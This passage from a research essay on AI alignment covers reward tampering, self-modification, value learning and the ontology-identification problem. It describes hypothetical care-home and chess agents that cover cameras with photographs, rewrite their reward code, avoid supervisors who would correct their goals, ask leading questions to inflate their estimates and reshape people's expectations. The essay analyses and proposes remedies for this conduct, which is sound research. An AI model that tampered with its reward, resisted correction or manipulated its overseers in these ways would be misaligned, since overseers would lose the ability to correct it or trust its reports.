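The incentive to tamper also depends on which sensors the agent needs for planning. If one camera supplies both the agent and its reward function, covering the lens deprives the agent of information it could use. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that one and still see where it is going, so Everitt and colleagues expect a stronger incentive to tamper. A model-based utility function takes the agent's own beliefs as input, so it has no separate camera for the agent to cover.

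### Attaching utility to the right variable

The camera image is also a variable in the model. An agent whose utility function refers to the image will tape up the photograph, and an accurate model will only help it do this well. Hibbard relies on the designer to specify that the utility function refers to the mood rather than the image. In systems such as Dreamer, which learn from recorded rewards, the outcome depends on which features of the modelled state the system attributes those rewards to.

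In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes an agent that learns one model of the world and another of its rewards. It can't evaluate the true reward function on imagined situations, so it has to learn about rewards by receiving them. Its desires are defined on the world model, and a simple learning process, which he calls a "demon", edits them whenever a reward differs from what the agent predicted. After an unexpected reward, this process might raise the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about, which could be food, a friend's company or the reward signal itself.

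Byrnes therefore distinguishes a strong wireheading drive, in which the agent wants only reward, from a weak one, in which it wants reward among other things. He expects the weak kind if any, and gives two reasons why even that might not develop. First, credit may go mainly to events just before the unexpected reward, in which case the reward signal comes too late to receive much of it. He calls the second reason "finders keepers". A child learns early that eating candy predicts certain rewards, and much later that certain neural signals predict them too. By then the idea of candy already predicts the rewards, so no prediction error remains to trigger an edit, and the child does not start to crave the neural signals.

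However, the learning process may favour simple functions of sensory input over abstract concepts, which would make "smiles in the image" more likely to receive credit than "happy residents". The finders-keepers effect protects the agent only while its rewards match its predictions. If the care-home agent has learned to want happy residents but then accidentally presses a green button that gives it a reward, the unpredicted reward may lead the editing process to make button presses desirable.

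Byrnes suggests putting a layer of learned "assessments" between the world model and the final score. One assessment might estimate how likely a plan is to involve eating salt. A much simpler function then combines a few dozen of these assessments, and can give the salt assessment more weight when the body is short of salt. He thinks people could inspect such a system more easily and change its motives at once, without retraining it. He also suggests finding the reward signal itself in the world model and fixing its desirability at neutral. This would require locating the reward signal in the model, which is the binding problem for a different variable.

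### Scoring plans with the present utility function

An agent that can rewrite its own code could replace "the residents are happy" with a function that always returns 1, and it would then not need a delusion box.

Hibbard argues in his Proposition 4 that the agent will not do this. He treats a policy as a rule that returns both an action and the policy that will choose the next action, and he values each policy with the present utility function. Switching to another policy could be strictly better only if that policy were still strictly better after some later observation. But the agent's own policy, by definition, picks the best available combination of action and next policy after every history, so no other policy can be strictly better and the agent keeps its own.

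The proof assumes that each time step counts for a constant fraction of the one before, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The proof does not depend on a world model, so, as Hibbard notes, the result is not specific to model-based utility functions.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption of strict improvement. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* notes that Hibbard's result establishes only that some optimal policy does not rewrite itself. Other policies might be equally good and still rewrite themselves, perhaps disastrously. The paper therefore examines which ways of valuing the future rule out harmful rewriting for every optimal policy. In its example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility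 function to 1 in all situations by typing a certain command instead of a move.

For example, suppose the agent expects a utility of 0.5 per step if it plays properly. After the rewrite, it would play carelessly and earn only 0.2 per step by the original standard. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a constant utility per step adds up to ten times the utility of a single step.

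| Type of agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy expected to choose future moves | Value of playing on | Value of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Either | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | The present one | The rewritten one | 5 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the rewrite because it does not foresee that it will play differently afterward, so it might damage itself by accident. The realistic agent declines the rewrite. The paper proves that every optimal policy of the realistic kind makes only harmless modifications in the situations it reaches, provided that the agent's beliefs and utilities don't depend on the modifications. The proof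 also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, which the paper recommends relaxing in future work.

A realistic agent chooses the plan that scores highest under its current utility function. The score it would compute after rewriting that function doesn't count, because only a hedonistic agent judges its plans by its future function. This helps answer a common objection, raised by another of Heinisch's commenters, that any working machine must compute some internal measure of success and choose the behaviour that maximises it, and so will always prefer to change the measure.

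A small game in a further comment on the same essay shows how a realistic agent plans around its future self, as if that self were another player with different goals. The agent chooses A or B twice. Choosing A both times is worth 10, A then B is worth −1, B then A is worth 0, and B both times is worth 1. Between the two choices, another program will swap the values of "A then A" and "A then B". If the agent starts with A, its future self will choose B, and the result is worth −1 by the agent's present standard. It should therefore start with B, after which its future self will choose B again, for a value of 1.

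As *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* acknowledges, a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist correction. This danger led Hibbard to separate the learning agent from the acting one. If the designers planned for the function to improve through learning, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short term. The theorem also covers only changes to the utility function, so the agent could still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened.

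### Present beliefs and future estimates

The remaining condition is that the model stays accurate. An agent with an inaccurate model may tape up the photograph in good faith, for instance because it wrongly predicts that this will cheer up the residents. A subtler problem arises when the agent can influence which model it will have later.

An agent can turn "make the residents happy" into a score for a plan in two ways. It can use how happy it now expects the residents to be if it carries out the plan, or how happy it expects to think they are afterwards. Under a single, fixed Bayesian model the two scores are equal, even though the second seems to invite self-deception. As in the earlier example of looking for a smile, the agent's possible future estimates average out to its present expectation for that plan.

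The two questions can have different answers when the agent refits its model, as Hibbard's 2012 definition allows it to do for each imagined history. Suppose the agent always uses the more probable of two models of a quiet resident. In the first, she is content and quiet by nature, and in the second, she is quiet because she is unhappy. The agent assigns them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so it uses the second and estimates her happiness at 0. If it switches to the first, its estimate will be 1.

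The agent can ask the resident a question, and asking does not affect her mood. If it asks "How are you today?", she answers positively with probability 0.8 if she is content and 0.3 if she is unhappy. If it asks "You're all right, aren't you?", those probabilities rise to 0.95 and 0.60.

If the agent asks the leading question and gets a positive answer, the content model has a weight of 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 and the unhappy model has a weight of 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36. The agent therefore switches to the content model, and its estimate rises from 0 to 1. Its current model, the unhappy one, predicts a positive answer with probability 0.60, so the agent expects its future estimate to be 0.60 on average. A positive answer to the neutral question would also make it switch, but its current model predicts one with a probability of only 0.30.

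| What the agent asks | Expected future estimate, keeping only the best model | Expected future estimate, averaging over both models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.40 |
| The neutral question | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| The leading question | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If the agent maximises its future estimate, it will ask the leading question because unhappy residents often say yes to it, even though asking makes the resident no happier. If the probabilities were reversed, the agent would start with the content model and an estimate of 1. Any question whose answer could change that estimate would then lower its expected score, so it would prefer not to ask.

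Hibbard's 2015 version, which keeps the same model for every imagined history, removes this incentive. The unhappy model scores all the resident's possible answers at 0. But the agent also sees no value in finding out which model is right, because it plans as if it already knew. Something else, such as Hibbard's separate training phase, has to correct the model. An agent that averages over both models avoids the steering and still values information that could improve its choices. However, its designer has to find the intended variable in every model, as with AIXI.

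Refitting can also change what the numbers in the model mean. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that is 90% confident the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might represent this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the utility function always reads the first number as the probability of state 1, replacing one model with the other will reverse the agent's behaviour, even though nothing in the world has changed.

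An agent that foresees this may try to preserve its current model, even when further training would make the model more accurate, or it could make sure its utility function changes with the model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no incentive to influence later models if it plans as though its current model will choose all its future actions. The result requires a fixed utility function and a model that affects the world only through the agent's actions. Such an agent will not resist retraining, but its designers still have to update the utility function whenever the model's format changes.

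### What an agent can tamper with

Everitt and colleagues classify tampering by which part of the reward process the agent interferes with. The agent can change the program that computes its reward, the feedback that trains this program, or the program's inputs. They group the first two as "reward function tampering" because interfering with either changes the function itself. They exclude merely exploiting a badly written function, such as by handing out biscuits to get button presses.

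| What the agent tampers with | Example in the care home | How to remove the incentive | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program that computes the reward | It edits the program so that the result is always 1 | Score plans with the present program | The contents of the program affect the world only through the agent's actions |
| The feedback that trains the program | It avoids a supervisor who would correct its goal | Plan as if the present program will stay in force | As above |
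| The inputs to the program | It tapes a photograph over the camera | Compute the reward from the agent's beliefs | The reward function reads those beliefs correctly |

Designers can combine these remedies. Everitt and colleagues credit Hibbard with basing rewards on beliefs. They analyze incentives using causal influence diagrams, graphs with arrows from causes to effects and separate symbols for the agent's decisions and its rewards. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. The graphs can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that an agent has one.

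Another version of the grid world shows how the remedies differ. The agent's program wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and a visit to the user corrects it. The agent can also change the rewards for rocks and diamonds itself, using two tiles. A standard reward-maximiser sets both rewards to 1 and collects everything. An agent that scores plans with its present program, and foresees that the program could change, avoids both the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as if the program will never change, it neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, so it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

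An agent that foresees changes to its goal protects the goal from both accidents and its designers. If it ignores the possibility of such changes, it accepts corrections but does nothing to guard against accidental changes. Even an agent that foresees changes may have reason to alter its own reward function under some conditions. For instance, if other people can inspect the function, changing it might convince them that the agent will cooperate.

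Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* divides wireheading differently, into an easy problem and a hard one. In the "easy problem of wireheading", an agent predicts what its reward system will report and maximises that prediction, so it has an incentive to hack the system. The solution is an "observation-utility agent", which applies its present utility function to the future it predicts instead of predicting what the function will report. This solution corresponds to scoring plans with the present program. The hard problem corresponds to tampering with feedback. It arises because designers usually can't write down the right utility function and want the agent to learn it from people, whose responses the agent can influence.

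Tampering with inputs does not fit neatly into either category. An observation-utility agent still computes utility from observations, and its current utility function may give a faked observation a high score. A model-based utility function avoids this if it refers to the right variable. The hard problem remains, because the agent can still influence the people who are supposed to say which variable is right.

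### When the goal comes from people

An agent that learns its values has to start with some. Armstrong (2015) notes in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent with no motivation would have no reason to do anything, including learn, and that most values give an agent a reason to prevent further changes to them. If the agent learns while it works, its current values have many chances to affect what it learns next.

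*value learners and wireheading* describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but whose present utility function does not favour any destination. Because that function rates every plan equally, the post argues that the drone must judge its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards. This resembles the hedonistic agent's mistake, but the post argues that the drone is updating a probability distribution over possible utility functions, given its history, rather than physically rewriting its function. However, the drone's actions help to determine that history, so a drone that prefers short trips might ask where to deliver the sandwich in a way that invites the answer "here is fine".

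*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* proves that value learning by itself provides little protection against wireheading. Its agent uses rewards as evidence about the true utility function. Suppose the agent considers the chess judge equally likely to favour winning or losing. It rigs its sensor to report 1 and then loses the game. If it treats the report as genuine, it concludes that the judge favours losing. It could predict this before acting, so it expects to assign that conclusion probability 1 later, even though it assigns it 0.5 now. The paper shows that an unconstrained agent of this kind values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

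The paper's remedy uses the mismatch to restrict the agent's actions. The agent has one estimate of the rewards it will receive in a given state and another of the rewards that the true utility function would assign there, averaged over the candidate functions. It may take only actions that lead to states where the two estimates agree. In the chess example, the agent is certain that the rigged sensor will report 1, but it sees only a 0.5 probability that the true function would assign 1 to a loss, so the rule forbids rigging. The agent can still learn, but it can't expect to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction. Nobody has to list the forbidden actions or find a "tampered sensor" variable in the model. The proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and the paper leaves open how to build a robust set of candidate functions that agrees with the reward predictions when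 nobody has tampered.

A different solution is to give the agent an accurate account of how people produce feedback, so that it treats manipulated answers as worthless. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that optimize the intended reward function and use feedback only as evidence about it. In the grid world, such an agent goes straight to a user it knows to be trustworthy. But the agent never observes the intended function, so the designer has to specify how feedback relates to that function because the agent can't learn this from data. If the designer gets the relationship wrong, the agent may ignore genuine corrections. Even if the designer gets it right, the agent's incentive to gather information may be strong enough that it interrogates people by force.

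The agent might also change the people whose values it uses. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, considers an agent whose utility function combines the values that simulated humans assign to possible histories. The agent can raise its score by making real people easier to please. This can happen even if every sensor is accurate and the model is correct, because people really do value their lives more highly after the agent has lowered their expectations. Using their values from one fixed date would remove the incentive. But the designers want the agent to keep up with changing values, and an agent that plans by the old values might remove any rule for updating them.

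Hibbard therefore compares how people would value the same history before and after an action. Suppose the residents would value the coming year at 0.5 now, but at 0.8 after the agent has persuaded them to expect less. The difference of 0.3 comes from the change in the residents, not from any improvement in the year. Under the strictest version of his rule, an action gets a value of 0 if it produces a positive difference at any later time. This would also penalise an agent for teaching a resident to enjoy chess, if she then valued the same year more highly. He offers weaker versions, one of which requires only that the average difference not be positive. The agent learns from past cases which actions get a value of 0, so Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that it will avoid similar actions in future. He suggests designers may have to settle for statistical confidence.

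### What the protection depends on

Everitt and colleagues conclude that basing rewards on the agent's beliefs solves the problem of tampered inputs, but only if the reward function can be used to determine correctly from those beliefs whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise, the agent can score well by getting into belief states that the function wrongly counts as success.

This condition is still an improvement on having to protect every camera and button from an agent that has an incentive to falsify them. Given the assumptions about planning, the agent has no incentive to corrupt its own model, so the relationship between its beliefs and the world should, at least in principle, stay stable enough for its designers to learn to interpret those beliefs. If they misinterpret them and choose a variable that tracks smiles instead of happiness, the agent will leave its camera alone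 but use its accurate model to make residents smile, even if they are miserable.

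## What it takes to locate a variable

To keep the care-home agent from pursuing smiles, the designer needs a specification that refers to the residents' happiness. This requires four conditions, and any one can fail even when the other three hold.

| Condition | What it requires | How "humans are happy" can fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The model contains something that corresponds to the concept | The model predicts smiles and button presses from the daily timetable and has no variable for mood |
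| Selection | The specification matches that thing | The model spreads mood over a dozen numbers, and the matching procedure checks one number at a time |
| Uniqueness | The specification matches nothing else | It also matches the moods of characters in the soap opera that the residents watch |
| Generalisation | The match holds beyond the cases used to find it | The variable tracks mood in every resident the designer checked, but not in residents on a new sedative |

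Existence, selection and uniqueness concern the cases the designer can examine during binding, while generalisation concerns every situation the agent meets afterwards, including those it causes.

If the model has no variable for mood, a better specification won't help, and the designer has to train a different model or choose a different goal. This failure of selection is easy to notice, since Hibbard expects an agent that finds no match either to fail or to keep learning so that it might find one. The soap opera case is worse because the agent has a goal and can pursue it by playing cheerful episodes all day. In the sedative case, the problem doesn't become visible until somebody prescribes the drug.

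### The dispute over smiling faces

Hibbard had been arguing about this example for years before he wrote about model-based utility functions. In 2001 he proposed building fairly simple machines that would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour led to it.

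Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected in 2003 that a euphoric drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a goal. Hibbard replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) that an intelligent machine would learn a model in which happiness goes with family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends. He was already comparing this to a baby's bond with its mother, which starts from warmth, milk and smiles and then grows richer. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, yet he never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

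This is a reason to think a capable agent would probably have a rich variable for happiness. But in the 2001 design, the reward comes from a recogniser of faces and voices. Apart from the comparison with babies, Hibbard did not explain what would shift the agent's goal from the recogniser's output to the richer variable.

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of the book chapter published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In it, he imagines a neural network trained to distinguish smiling human faces from frowning ones. The network might put a tiny picture of a smiley-face in the same class as a smiling human. According to the passage quoted in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a superintelligence with that network as its values might then fill the galaxy with such pictures once it had its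 own nanotechnology, although it would have appeared to work until then.

Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that any technology capable of superintelligence would also recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, so tiny smiley-faces would not fool it. He had also changed his design in 2004 so that the recogniser would keep learning instead of being hard-wired. Agreement from the people it currently recognised would reinforce it. In his public *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they required a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a drawing from a face.

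Yudkowsky (2006) replied that people never get the chance to correct the mistake in time. While the machine is weak, it can't manufacture smiley-faces, so nobody tells it that manufactured ones don't count. Once it can, it makes so many that they outweigh its creators' frowns.

His longer reply, *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 12 June 2006), distinguishes two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. A computer can discriminate between two images, meaning detect that they differ, by comparing pixels. Classifying them requires deciding which are examples of a concept, and the pixels don't determine that. Suppose the training data consist of three human smiles, labelled positive, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labelled negative. The machine then encounters eighteen new items, including two human smiles and three smiley-faces. One rule accepts only the human smiles and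 another also accepts the smiley-faces. Both fit the original fifteen labels perfectly, so more computing power does not help to choose between them.

*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) counts the ways of sorting black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels into positive and negative. Each image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them. A smaller example shows why collecting more labels may not help. Suppose each case is described by whether a mouth curves upwards, whether a voice sounds warm and whether a living person is present. There are then eight kinds of case and 2^8 = 256 ways of sorting them. If every label comes from a resident of the care home, the labels can settle only the four kinds with a living person, however many residents are included. The other four can still be sorted in 2^4 = 16 ways, and half of these count a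 smiling statue with a warm recorded voice as happy.

A machine can therefore, without contradiction, know exactly how a statue differs from a resident and still have a goal that counts both. However, the counting argument does not show that any particular machine will have such a goal. As Yudkowsky himself wrote, the choice among rules that fit the data depends on how the learner generalises, and a learner that generalises as people do could settle on the intended rule.

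Hibbard (2006) relied on something like this in his last reply of that month. He accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than his own. But he argued that people understand one another because they agree on most classifications, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to classify as they do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. He granted that some cases will be ambiguous, but said hardly anyone thinks a molecular smiley-face is a human. Yudkowsky had already objected that, under the 2004 design, tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might count as agreement.

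Hibbard's consensus is broad for "human" but rather narrower for "happy". Rewarding a system for agreeing with people can also teach it either what they mean or what they will say. Fifteen years later, this distinction became central to a research problem.

### Four ways to bind a specification

The designer can describe the intended variable formally, by its place in the model. Hibbard did this with "variable that neither o nor p shows", which worked because he knew how many variables there would be. A designer might describe happiness as whatever rises when friends visit and makes people smile, but politeness also fits that description, so it doesn't pick out a unique variable. Adding more causes and effects to the description will exclude some of the other variables that fit, as long as the model divides up the world roughly as the designer expects.

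A description in ordinary English needs an interpreter, which today would probably be a language model. Language models handle everyday words well, which makes Hibbard's confidence in machine recognition look more justified than it did in 2006. But the interpreter's concept may still cover different things from the designer's. An engineer who asks for a fusion power generator assumes it will be safe to stand next to, while a system with a deep theory of fusion might use a concept that covers only efficient energy production. The agent also has to compute its utility from the interpreted concept. If it is instead rewarded whenever the engineer presses a button, it might understand the request perfectly and still hand over a design with a flaw that she will notice only after pressing it.

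*Labelled examples.* The designer can instead collect situations, label each one "happy" or "not happy", and train a probe on the model's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier, and in the simplest case its output is a weighted sum. Suppose that the model has one number for a resident's mood and another for her smile, each 0 or 1, and that the two agree in every labelled example. The probe computes

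w₁ · mood + w₂ · smile,

and it fits every label as long as w₁ + w₂ = 1. Training methods often prefer small weights, which here means minimising w₁² + w₂², and the result is 0.5 for each. An unhappy resident who smiles out of politeness then scores 0.5. If the agent uses this probe as its utility function, it gets half the available utility for producing a smile without any happiness.

The model in this example satisfies existence because it has a separate, perfectly accurate variable for mood, and the labels are also correct. But residents in the data smile exactly when they are happy, so the labels fit smiling as well as they fit mood. Including a few residents who smile out of politeness when they are unhappy would fix this, provided that somebody knows they are unhappy. Experiments are needed to determine how well probes work in trained networks.

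For a reward predictor like Dreamer's reward head, "the task is done" and "a reward is recorded" fit the data equally well whenever the recording works as intended. When it doesn't, "a reward is recorded" fits better. Suppose 12 of 1,000 button presses in the care home happened because somebody sat on the button. A predictor that tracks happiness gets those 12 wrong, while one that tracks presses gets none wrong, so a larger and cleaner training run makes the unwanted press-tracking predictor more likely.

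The designer could disconnect the button and have a nurse record her judgement of each resident instead. That removes the accidental presses, but the variable "what the nurse wrote down" now fits the records without error. Any source of labels introduces a rival variable of this kind.

*Matching text to latent states.* GenRL, a system that Mazzaglia and colleagues published in 2024, needs no task rewards. It starts from a pretrained model that converts both videos and sentences into vectors, placing a clip of somebody running near the words "a person running". A network called the connector learns to turn clip vectors into sequences of latent states in the agent's world model. A smaller network corrects for a systematic difference between text and video vectors. When the designer enters a task, the system generates a matching sequence of latent states, and the agent practises inside its world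 model until its states resemble that sequence. FOUNDER, a 2025 successor, maps the instruction to a goal state in the world model and rewards the agent for getting closer to it, measured by the predicted number of steps remaining.

This comes close to the matching procedure that Hibbard left out of his paper. But the connector learns what videos look like. Given "a contented resident", it will produce states that match the clips people would caption that way, and most of those presumably show someone smiling. The published tasks, such as running or opening a microwave, hardly test this because success is visible on the screen.

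### Translating between two models

All four methods assume that "happiness" already has a definite meaning and that the difficulty is finding it. But the word gets its meaning from the speaker's model of the world. John Wentworth pointed this out in 2020 and called the resulting difficulty the pointers problem.

He represents a person, in simplified form, as an agent with a causal model of the world, whose variables are together written as X. The agent chooses the action a with the highest expected utility, E[u(X) | do(a)], where "do" means that the agent sets the action itself. Almost every variable in u is latent. People care about friends, trees and houses, which they infer from the light and sound that reach them. They care about the actual values of these variables, not only their own estimates. For example, someone who pays a company to engrave her name on a spacecraft leaving the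 solar system wants the name to be there, even though she can never check.

An AI working for this person has its own model, with different variables, so it needs a translation, which can be written as a function f from states of its model to states of hers. If her utility function is u, the AI should assign utility u(f(s)) to its state s. One formal proposal starts from a coarse model that contains the variables she cares about. Each detailed hypothesis the AI considers must then come with its own f, and translating a state and then advancing it one time step must give a result compatible with advancing it first and then translating. Her utility function then applies to every hypothesis, even before the AI has found out which is true. Several translations may still meet these requirements, and the AI cannot always tell from observations which hypothesis is right.

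The AI can't recover u by watching what people do, because different utility functions can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a carer wants residents to be happy and judges, as in the earlier example, that happiness has probability 0.86 after a smile and 0.27 without one. Her colleague has no interest in mood and assigns a utility of 0.86 to a smile and 0.27 to its absence. Given the same evidence, they rank the residents' situations identically. More generally, calculating the expected value of the original utility function for each combination of observations and actions gives a new utility function that never mentions a latent variable but produces the same behaviour. The two functions differ, however, if the AI learns from a medical test that a smiling resident is miserable, since the carer's function then gives 0 and her colleague's still gives 0.86.

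Asking people has its own difficulties. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and has her rank them. Some of these worlds have a genocide in a remote country, but she ranks them lower only when the pictures happen to include a news report about it. The AI learns from her rankings that genocides should be kept out of the news. It could instead describe its possible actions, but she could rank those reliably only if her own model included them and predicted their consequences well. Neither is likely if she uses the AI because it predicts better than she does.

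The person's model therefore predicts poorly but has the right variables, which the AI's more accurate model may lack. One response is that the AI should adopt the person's prior beliefs along with her utility function. If the evidence would persuade her to trust the AI's model, an AI that starts from her beliefs will come to trust it too, so it loses nothing by adopting them. This is reasonable for an ideal reasoner, but people's actual beliefs are often badly wrong. Defenders of the idea therefore mean the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection, which are at least as hard to specify as happiness.

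### No counterpart, or no way to point to it

Some things people value may have no counterpart in the world or in an accurate model of it. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy. What an agent should do when a concept turns out to refer to nothing is a separate question. Other concepts, such as trees, almost certainly do have a counterpart. Trees all over the Earth share a pattern, so even an AI whose model is very different from ours could learn about other trees by examining one.

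In the discussion of Wentworth's proposal, one critic argued that an advanced AI will understand English, so people can find the variable they want by naming it. Making the AI care about that variable would then be a separate problem of motivation. Wentworth replied that even if a matching variable exists, people still have to identify it, or refer to it in some other reliable way, before they can build a goal on it.

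The critic then imagined four aliens who have all learned what humans mean by happiness. The first obeys any command it understands. The second has to be trained with rewards, the third can acquire human values only through brain surgery, and the fourth would have to be bred over millennia to have them. Each alien seems to need a different kind of pointer: a sentence, some labelled examples, a cluster of neurons, or a long process of selection. On this view, "pointing" has become a name for the whole task of making an AI safe.

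Wentworth answered that the same difficulty occurs in all four cases. The sentence must cover everything the alien would not guess, the examples must reward happiness and nothing that resembles it, and the surgeon must find the right neurons. In the terms used here, all four aliens satisfy existence, but selection, uniqueness and generalisation remain to be solved. The critic's separate problem of motivation is small for an agent with an explicit utility function, because whatever variable the designer connects to the function becomes the goal. The problem is much larger for a system whose goals emerge from training.

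### A translator and a simulator

The best-known form of the problem comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor inside the AI forecasts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. But a thief could take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast would look perfect, even if the predictor's internal state represented the theft.

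ARC wants to train a "reporter", a network that takes the predictor's internal state and a question as input and outputs an answer. People label the cases where they are confident about the diamond, and training adjusts the reporter until it reproduces their labels. At least two kinds of reporter would reproduce them. A direct translator reads its answer from whatever represents the diamond in the predictor's state. A human simulator outputs what a person watching the forecast video would conclude.

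In the care home, the question is whether a resident is happy.

| Case | Truth | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She laughs with a friend | Happy | Happy | Happy | Happy |
| She weeps alone | Unhappy | Unhappy | Unhappy | Unhappy |
| She hides her misery from the person labelling the case | Unhappy | Happy | Unhappy | Happy |
| A photograph of her smiling covers the lens, and nobody labels the case | Unhappy | None | Unhappy | Happy |

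The two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. Where people make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because the translator's true answer counts as an error. Removing every doubtful label takes away the simulator's advantage but doesn't make training favour the translator. The designer wants a reporter for cases like the photograph, which people can't judge for themselves.

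This also makes Hibbard's disagreement with Yudkowsky more precise. Hibbard wanted to reward the machine for classifying as people do, and a human simulator earns that reward at least as reliably as a translator does. The simulator would even classify the molecular smiley-face correctly if a person could see what it was. It would misclassify things when the evidence available to people is misleading, which can happen without exotic technology.

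ARC looked for features of training that would favour the translator. One idea is to penalise reporters that take a long time to compute their answers. The simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the video, while the translator might only have to look something up. But if the predictor is much larger than a human mind and describes the world in unfamiliar terms, translation could take longer than simulation. It could also be more complex, so a preference for simple reporters faces the same problem. Another idea is to have AI assistants help the people who label the data, so that they judge more cases correctly. But in cases where the labels are still unreliable, a reporter can simulate a person with an assistant.

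These are worst-case arguments. ARC rejected a method if it could describe a plausible way for training to produce the simulator, regardless of how likely that was. The report therefore shows that correct answers on checkable cases do not guarantee a translator, but not how often ordinary training would find one. It covers only questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

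### What a finite set of labels can settle

One response to ARC's report supposes that somebody has found an automatic solution and follows up the consequences. It defines an "automated ontology identifier" as a method that takes a predictor and a finite set of correct labels and returns a reporter. All the labels come from an "easy set" E, made up of cases that people can recognise as easy and always answer correctly. The reporter must satisfy two requirements:

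- It is conservative, meaning that it never answers yes when the truth is no. It may answer no when the truth is yes.
- It is helpful, meaning that it answers yes in at least one case outside E.

Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a reporter that always answers no is conservative and one that always answers yes is helpful. To keep the task fair, the identifier is required to succeed only when some simple function of the predictor's internal computation would meet both requirements.

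A method that meets both can be applied repeatedly. Let B₀ be the easy cases in which the answer is yes, and let B₁ be the cases in which the first reporter answers yes. Neither set contains an error, so neither does their union B₀ ∪ B₁, which includes at least one case that people could not have labelled. Each new round adds the new cases to the easy set, trains another predictor and runs the identifier again. Every round adds at least one correct yes, so if the number of cases is finite and suitable predictors can always be found, the process eventually finds them all. For infinitely many cases, the response shows only that the process would have every answer right if it reached a point where further rounds added nothing. It does not show that the process must reach such a point.

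If this is possible, a limited set of easy labels can determine the correct use of a concept in every situation. According to the response, this is hard to believe because people decide how to extend a concept partly by what they want it for. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, then had to decide how to treat a highly experienced pilot from another country who had no local licence. Several ways of extending the category were consistent with their past practice, and they chose one that suited their purposes. In a similar example from *Magical Categories*, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether switching off a patient's life support is murder, since nobody at the time had to consider it.

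The labels in the easy set concern plain matters of fact and contain no information about anyone's purposes, so the response questions where an identifier would get that information. The identifier could avoid this problem by refusing to answer in unfamiliar situations, but then it would have to know which differences matter. If surgery turned a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would work, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond would be as good as the original, and moving or rotating the dog would do it no harm. An owner who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could not have warned the system that mirroring the dog would kill it.

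The response argues informally, without proving it, that no automatic method can provide both guarantees from such labels. One reply objects that the argument changes the question halfway through. The definitions restrict C, the full set of cases, to those where the question has an objective answer. The puzzle about values comes from cases where it has none, such as a diamond ground to dust, and these do not belong in C. If C includes them, the assumption that suitable predictors can always be found becomes doubtful, so it is no surprise that it leads to a strange result.

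According to another reply, a reporter does not need to cover every case. It can answer "ambiguous", and an agent whose goal is to keep the diamond safe can choose plans that get a clear yes. There may also be many cases that people can't label but that raise no new question about what the words mean, and the repeated process could stop before reaching cases that do. The mirrored dog is a problem for this reply because the plan looks like a clear yes to anyone who asks only whether the dog's organs are healthy. The agent can avoid such a plan only if the reporter labels it ambiguous.

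The argument also depends heavily on the demand for perfection. Suppose each round has an independent 1% chance of admitting a false yes, which then becomes a label for the next round. The chance of having no false yes after 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Repeating a very reliable method therefore does not make it infallible, but the argument gives no reason to think a very reliable method is impossible. It also does not rule out people studying a particular model piece by piece until they understand its variables, and deciding for themselves how their concepts apply to what they find.

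## Whether different world models must share variables

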